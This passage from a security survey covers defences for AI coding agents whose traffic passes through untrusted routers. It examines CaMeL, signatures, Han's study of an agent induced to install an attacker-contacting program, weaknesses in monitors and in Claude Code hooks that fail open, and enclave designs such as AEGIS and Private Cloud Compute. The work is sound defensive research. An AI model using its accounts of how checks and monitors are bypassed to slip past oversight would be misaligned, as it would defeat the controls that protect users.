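CaMeL cut the attack's success rate by about a third, but its labels may not be the cause. Delimiters reduced the rate nearly as much, although they only change the prompt and can't prevent a router from editing the answer afterwards. Some attacks probably failed because the agent wasn't working properly. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of the users' travel-booking tasks, yet the attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of those cases.

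The experiment used one model and one benchmark, and Luo and colleagues were comparing their own defence with others'. A version of CaMeL with stricter policies might have stopped more attacks. Still, the experiment shows that a design that stops nearly all prompt injections can fail in half the cases when the attacker sits on the route. CaMeL's designers never claimed to protect against such an attacker.

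### Where the check has to go

To close this gap, the client has to verify the plan's origin after the answer arrives and before the interpreter runs any of it. A check at the router is useless if the router is the attacker. A check on individual tool calls comes too late to detect that the plan has changed, because each call may match the altered plan. Luo and colleagues correctly place their signature check on the user's machine.

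Luo and colleagues' signature would need a change to protect CaMeL. It covers structured tool calls but not the text of the answer, and CaMeL's plan is a program in that text. They note that agents that run code from the text need a signature that also covers that code.

A signature would show that the plan came from the provider, and labels would keep a hostile email from redirecting it. The quarantined model's answers are less critical because the interpreter already treats them as untrusted, so a router that altered them could do roughly what an attacker's email can do. A company that couldn't get signatures might call the planning model directly from the provider and use a router only for the quarantined model. This would protect the plan, but the router could still read the emails.

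Until providers sign their answers, a client can also use rules that don't depend on the plan. For example, it might let the agent send email only to addresses that the user typed or that appear in the company's directory. The laptop has its own copy of both, so the router can't change them. The router could still choose the wrong colleague, but not an outsider.

A monitor that treats the model as an attacker, like the one by Wu and colleagues, can also detect a forbidden command whether the model or the router wrote it. But neither this monitor nor the address rule can detect a harmful change that stays within the rules, such as a weakened security check in a patch. To detect such a change, the client has to know whether the provider's model wrote the patch, and even a genuine patch may be faulty.

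### Comparing defences by layer

The benchmarks above mostly count how many attacks succeed. An attack can fail because the model recognised it or because the agent's software blocked it, and a defender needs to know which happened to decide what to improve. In a study published in October 2026, Han tried to separate the two by recording all traffic between the agents and the models at a gateway under the researcher's control and sorting each attack into one of four classes.

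| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | The model recognised the attack and refused, or did only the harmless part of the task |
| B | The model began the malicious steps, then stopped by itself |
| C | The model carried out the malicious steps, but the agent's software blocked them |
| D | The attack succeeded |

The study covers three agent programs, each with five commercial models, and 1,000 cases. In the attack, another agent sends the victim agent a task meant to make it install a program that contacts the attacker. Once that program is running, the attacker no longer needs the victim agent, so later checks on that agent's tool calls have nothing to inspect.

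Recording the traffic is a sound way to find out which part of a system stopped an attack, but the resulting rates are less useful for ranking defences. Han tuned the attack to produce cases in all four classes, so the share of successes reflects that tuning and doesn't show how well the agents would resist an ordinary attacker.

The interception rate, defined as the share of all attacks in class C, is also easy to misread. Suppose the attacks on one agent divide into 80% A, 15% C and 5% D, and those on another into 20% A, 40% C and 40% D. The second agent has the higher interception rate, but its software blocked only half of the attacks that got past the model, while the first agent's software blocked three-quarters. C / (C + D) would be a better measure of the software.

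Under the four classes, a success can also be credited to the wrong layer. Han found that models recognised malicious content much more often when the agent labelled it as coming from an untrusted source. The agent's software adds the label, but if the model then refuses, the refusal counts as the model's success. In Han's explanation, the way content enters the agent is a separate layer, which fits this result better than the four classes do.

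The labelling experiment is the most useful part of the study for choosing defences because it changes one thing at a time. Its results support telling the model where text comes from, though a model may still ignore a label that FIDES would enforce. The study doesn't compare CaMeL, FIDES or signatures, and its gateway was honest, so it can't show which would work best behind a dishonest router.

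### The three conditions of a reference monitor

Anderson's conditions give another way to compare the controls. They require that a monitor checks every access, that those it checks can't alter it, and that people can verify it completely.

| Control | Checks every access? | Safe from alteration? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of domains and packages in the agent | No, programs that the agent starts can act unseen | Only if the agent can't edit its own settings | Yes |
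| Review by a language model | Only calls that someone sends it | The code may be, but the attacker writes some of what it reads | No |
| Label policies in FIDES or CaMeL | Every tool call, but not the origin of the plan | Yes, if the agent's tools can't reach the policy engine | Possibly, but the labels for each tool must also be right |
| Network limits outside the agent | Every connection, but not every action | Yes, if the agent lacks administrator rights | Usually |
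| Signature check | Every signed response, but not what it does | Yes, if the key didn't come through the router | Yes |

None of the five meets all three conditions for every kind of harm. The network limit comes closest, but only for keeping data from unapproved servers. It can't be used to check edits to files on the laptop.

Whether a check meets the first condition can depend on small details of the software. Claude Code lets users run their own program, called a hook, before each tool call. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a hook must explicitly refuse a call to block it. If the hook crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the normal approval process, and in a session with automatic approval it runs. A mistyped file name in the settings disables the check without any warning. A developer who relies on such a hook should make it refuse anything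 it can't interpret, and test it with a command it should block.

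## Hardware enclaves and attested inference

A client can refuse to run a router's bad command, but it can't stop the router from reading the requests it has to forward. Enclaves are meant to prevent this by running the program in memory that the machine's operator can't read or change, though the operator can still switch the machine off. An enclave is useful only if the client can tell it from an ordinary machine whose operator claims to run an enclave.

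### How a client checks an enclave

Suppose the developer's commercial router runs in an enclave. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash *m* of the complete program it has loaded. The program creates a key *k* for its encrypted connections. A small program on the developer's laptop then sends a fresh random value *N*, and the hardware returns a signed statement:

*ρ* = Sign<sub>*hw*</sub>(*m*, *N*, *H*(*k*))

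The hardware's maker vouches for the signing key *hw*, so an ordinary machine can't produce the signature. The laptop verifies the signature and compares *m* with the expected hash. The random value shows that the operator isn't reusing a statement saved before changing the program.

The laptop also checks that *k* is the key of the connection it is using. Without this check, the operator could pass on a genuine statement from an enclave while decrypting the developer's requests on an ordinary machine. Finally, the laptop rejects an enclave running in debugging mode. It sends the request only if every check succeeds.

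A client needs to verify an enclave before sending it a request. Xie and colleagues point out that some existing gateways let the client do this only afterward, when a fake enclave would already have the cloud key.

### What the hash doesn't show

Attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless. A program that copied every prompt to the operator's disk would also have a valid hash, so someone has to check what the program does. The operator can help by publishing source code that always compiles to the same bytes. The developer, or someone she trusts, can then read the code, compile it and compute the hash that her laptop should check for.

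The operator could still publish a clean version and give one customer a different one. A transparency log, which is a public list of releases that the operator can add to but not remove from, makes this hard to hide. If laptops accept only programs in the log, everyone can see a version made for one customer. The log doesn't stop an operator from releasing a bad version openly or by mistake. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release in October and could have logged it just as easily.

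### A router that can't read its traffic

Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS in June 2026. It keeps only three things inside an enclave: the endpoint of the client's TLS connection, the code that relays requests and answers, and a list of permitted provider addresses. If the enclave held a complete router, customers would have to review a large program that changes often.

Everything else stays on the host, the operator's ordinary machine around the enclave. The host checks customers' credentials, chooses a provider account, stores the provider keys, counts tokens and manages the service. When a request arrives, the enclave requests a provider from the host. The host returns the provider's name and a key, and the enclave looks up the address in its own list. No field in these messages can hold a network address or any text from the conversation.

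The enclave relays each message unchanged, so it can't translate between two companies' formats. A developer whose agent uses one provider's format couldn't switch to another provider as easily as she can with an ordinary router. In return, the operator can change its billing or account management without changing the program's hash, so customers don't have to review the program again.

### Four security properties

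Xie and colleagues define what AEGIS should guarantee against an operator who controls the host.

| Property | What the operator can't do | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Tell apart two requests that look the same in length, timing and other visible details | See those details |
| Destination authority | Send a readable request to an address outside the built-in list | Choose among the listed providers |
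| Faithful relay | Get the provider or the client to accept an altered message | Make a request fail |
| Streaming integrity | Pass off a shortened answer as complete | Cut an answer short in a way the client can detect |

The definition of confidentiality works like a guessing game. The operator picks two requests that look the same from outside, for example two that differ only in the characters of the cloud key. The client sends one of them, chosen by a hidden coin toss *β*, and the operator makes a guess *β*′. The operator's advantage is

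Adv<sup>conf</sup> = |Pr[*β*′ = *β*] − ½|

An advantage of zero means that the operator can only guess. The paper proves that the operator's advantage is at most the sum of the advantages in five attacks: reading the enclave's memory, making its program misbehave, forging an attestation, and breaking each of the two encrypted connections. If all five are negligible, the operator's advantage is too.

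The proof assumes that the relay program leaks nothing more than the visible details. Xie and colleagues support this with tests and code review but haven't proved it. A bug that wrote part of a prompt to an error message would therefore break confidentiality without contradicting the theorem.

### Tests against a dishonest host

The researchers built AEGIS on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service. They tested AEGIS and an ordinary router against the four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, tampering only when a trigger appears, and searching requests for secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary router and failed on AEGIS.

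This is good evidence that the design works as intended, but the four successes are not independent. Each attack requires readable text, so removing access to the text stops them all. The tests of the remaining connections between host and enclave are more informative. The host's attempts to name an unlisted provider or redirect a request failed. When the host reported a different model name from the one in the request, the provider still received the original name. A recording of the host's traffic during a live answer contained only encrypted data.

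For a small request, AEGIS took a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds as an ordinary program, so the enclave added 2.0 milliseconds. Few users would notice the difference, since a model call takes about a second. Large requests take longer because every byte has to cross into the enclave. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds.

### Can a customer audit the code?

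The relay has 851 lines of code. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434. These figures exclude the shared tools that build and run the relay, which customers must also trust.

Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. One of the two faults Codex missed let the host control the model name inside a request, so a dishonest operator could have switched models.

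Ten faults are too few to establish how reliable such audits are. Even if an audit finds all ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also planted the faults in a minimal example, whereas an operator who wanted to spy on customers would try to disguise the flaw. Xie and colleagues therefore treat the result as a sign that agents can review a program this small, not as proof that an audit would find everything.

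### What AEGIS takes for granted

AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest. The researchers connected it to three services, including OpenRouter, which is itself a router. AEGIS can deliver a request to OpenRouter unchanged, but it has no control over which companies then read it. It would also deliver, unchanged, a harmful tool call that resulted from a prompt injection.

This protection also assumes that the hardware is sound. Even if it is, the operator sees the length and timing of messages, the number of tokens and the provider used. That is enough to infer conversations through traffic analysis, as an eavesdropper can, and the operator can collect training data for the analysis through its own accounts. Xie and colleagues suggest adding padding inside the enclave, where the operator couldn't switch it off, but they haven't built this.

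An ordinary gateway between the developer and AEGIS could still read everything, just as OpenRouter could in front of Phala's enclaves. To prevent this, her laptop would have to connect directly to the AEGIS enclave, or the gateway would need an enclave of its own.

Unlike signed responses, AEGIS hides the request and requires nothing new from the provider. But it doesn't give the developer a signed record to show others later.

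### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A provider can run the model in protected hardware so that its own staff can't read prompts during processing. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers keep no user data after answering and give administrators no privileged access while running. Apple's devices send data only to servers running Apple-approved software.

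Outsiders can check much of how Apple's Private Cloud Compute works. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists published source code, including the parts that create and check attestations and the filter that limits what servers may write to logs. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains that researchers can inspect each release, check the transparency log and run the server software on a Mac.

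An outside researcher used this environment to find a flaw, CVE-2026-20685. It earned him $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an account from the security company he works with. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with full system rights while a server was starting. Attestation didn't cover the configuration files, so a server could have the correct software hash and still start with altered settings. Apple has fixed the flaw. The case supports Apple's decision to open the system to inspection and shows why a client needs to know exactly what the hash covers.

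In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the user's device without Apple's help and sent their own queries to the model. But nobody outside Apple can observe how it prepares its servers, so users have to rely on audits such as Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026 and includes a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young.

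In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that outsiders will be able to inspect all the software there too. It said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

### Google's Private AI Compute

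Google launched a similar system in November 2025. It first used the system for suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries in a recording app, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Enclaves on AMD processors receive and route requests, while the models run on Google's AI chips (TPUs) in a hardened system without administrator access.

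At launch, outsiders could verify much less about Google's system than about Apple's. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger of hashes of the server programs. A hash shows whether a program has changed, but not what it does. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestations later.

The phone also relied on Google to check the enclave, instead of checking it directly as the developer's laptop does with AEGIS. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the phone trusted a fixed public key. One of Google's internal services held the matching private key and used it only for servers that another internal service had approved after checking their attestation.

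Anderson and colleagues, of the security company NCC Group, spent 100 working days reviewing the system for Google. They concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data, for example by approving a modified server. Their review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform or the phone apps.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces changes to Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If devices do this without relying on Google's internal services, the change will close much of the gap with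 Apple.

Google also plans to let the system remember earlier conversations. It would store them encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and decrypt them briefly inside an enclave. Until now, the system has deleted everything at the end of each task, so an attacker who broke into an enclave could get only current requests. With memory, the attacker might also get older material decrypted for those requests.

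### What confidential processing costs

Other companies can build comparable services from ordinary cloud hardware. They use an Intel or AMD processor to isolate a virtual machine from its host, pair the processor with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, and encrypt the data that passes between the two. Xie and colleagues list Tinfoil and Privatemode among the services that already let customers verify such a system before sending a prompt.

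The main drawback of hardware enclaves is that they reduce throughput, the amount of text a machine can process in a given time. If throughput falls by a fraction *x*, a provider needs 1/(1 − *x*) times as many machines to do the same work.

| Hardware | Loss of throughput | Extra machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 4–8% | 4–9% |
| NVIDIA B200, well configured | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| NVIDIA B200, standard software | 30–40% | 43–67% |

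*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) is the source of the H100 figures and also found that the loss shrinks when the server handles more requests at once or longer ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 by running the same work on one machine with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small loss, but their comparison is well designed and they also report the bad results.

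Asad and Grunseid trace the performance loss to two sources: a fixed delay each time the main processor hands work to the GPU, and the encryption of traffic between GPUs. The delay matters less if the GPU handles many requests at once. Calculations on the GPU itself are not slower. This explains how badly configured software can lose so much performance on the same hardware.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. A provider that looks only at average throughput may therefore underestimate the spare capacity it needs for busy periods.

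In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its AI chips that cloud customers can use for confidential processing. AMD claims it is the first cloud TPU system with such protection in hardware, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). Google claims almost no loss of performance. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge the protection.

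### Physical attacks on memory

Enclaves depend on the processor encrypting what it writes to memory. In 2025, several research groups showed that someone who can open the machine and attach a device between the processor and memory can get around this encryption. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device built for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

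Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repetitions and, in some cases, work out a secret from them. Chuang and colleagues obtained a key that Intel processors use for attestation, which let them sign false attestations for programs running without any protection. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. One of the applications they broke was a front end for a language model. Its users would have seen a valid attestation while the operator read their prompts.

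Intel responded to the physical attack described in *TEE.fail* (2025) by repeating that it doesn't design its hardware enclaves to resist such attacks. A software update can't fix the problem because the encryption is built into the chip.

Defenders of enclaves reply that an attacker needs physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres make this difficult, and proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about assuring clients of which data centre a machine is in. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to use such location checks or to accept only specific processors.

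This reply is convincing only for operators who can't physically reach the machines. A router company that rents enclaves from Amazon can't enter Amazon's buildings, so it can't carry out the attack. An anonymous reseller with machines in his own basement could, so his attestation provides little assurance unless it also proves where the machine is. Customers of a large cloud company still have to trust its guards and technicians, even if they no longer have to trust its administrators.

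Better hardware might remove the problem. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* argues that past failures reflect low demand for high-security enclaves rather than a basic limit of the technology. It says Intel once included stronger memory protection but dropped it because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues explain that capacity was another reason, since the older design protected at most 512 megabytes and the newer one was meant to reach a terabyte. A language model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, far more than the older design could protect.

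### Trust in the chip maker

Anderson and colleagues point out that whoever designs a chip could add a hidden way to extract data, and customers can't inspect a chip the way they can inspect source code. Chipmakers also make mistakes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret an older AMD server processor uses to derive its attestation keys. A guarded building offers little protection against such an attack, because the attacker doesn't have to touch the machine.

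How much this matters depends on who makes the chip and who runs the service. Google does both for Private AI Compute, so a user who doesn't trust Google gains little from attestation by Google's chips. Apple is in the same position on its own servers.

On Google's cloud, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could expose user data, and keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple says this protects against supply-chain tampering. Requiring two vendors should also prevent an attacker from forging the full attestation with a single stolen key, although the vendors could still collude or both be compromised.

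### Data outside the enclave

An enclave protects data only while the data stay inside. The developer's agent still saves the conversation on her laptop, and tools that receive her data keep their own records. With AEGIS, the operator holds the provider keys and the credential that identifies her as a customer, so an attacker who broke into the host and stole them could run up bills without reading any prompts.

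Programs inside an enclave can also leak data by mistake through logs or crash reports. Apple's published log filter addresses leaks through logs. Google blocks outgoing data by default and removes user data from crash reports as far as possible. These rules are part of the software, so someone has to check them like any other code. Service credentials need similar care, since the change to start-up scripts on Phala's machines made enclaves send out their own secrets.

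### Looking for abuse without reading prompts

Model providers usually scan or read conversations to detect people who use their models for fraud or malware. If the provider can't see the prompts, it may not notice the abuse.

Google's answer is to run the filter in an enclave as well. Anderson and colleagues describe protected servers that check each response against Google's policies before it goes back to the user. The filter processes the plaintext without exposing it to Google's staff. For general monitoring, Google uses aggregate statistics that are meant to reveal nothing about any individual user.

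This works for blocking individual answers, but investigation is harder. A person can't read a suspicious conversation to check whether the filter was right. Google also separates users' identities from their requests so that an attacker can't single out one person's data. This also makes it hard to notice that one user has triggered the filter 50 times. The provider could program the enclave to report such users, and attestation would let outsiders confirm that the program reports nothing else. However, users would have to accept that a false alarm could expose them.

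### Computing on encrypted prompts

In principle, cryptography can protect a prompt without trusted hardware. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. With multi-party computation, several companies each process part of the disguised data, and only a large group of them working together could recover it. Anderson and colleagues judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was many orders of magnitude too slow for AI inference and that multi-party computation was also infeasible in practice. This was a general judgement, not a measurement of a particular system. Both methods can handle simple tasks such as creating a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times as much computation. A millionfold slowdown, for example, would turn a one-second answer into one that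 takes eleven and a half days.
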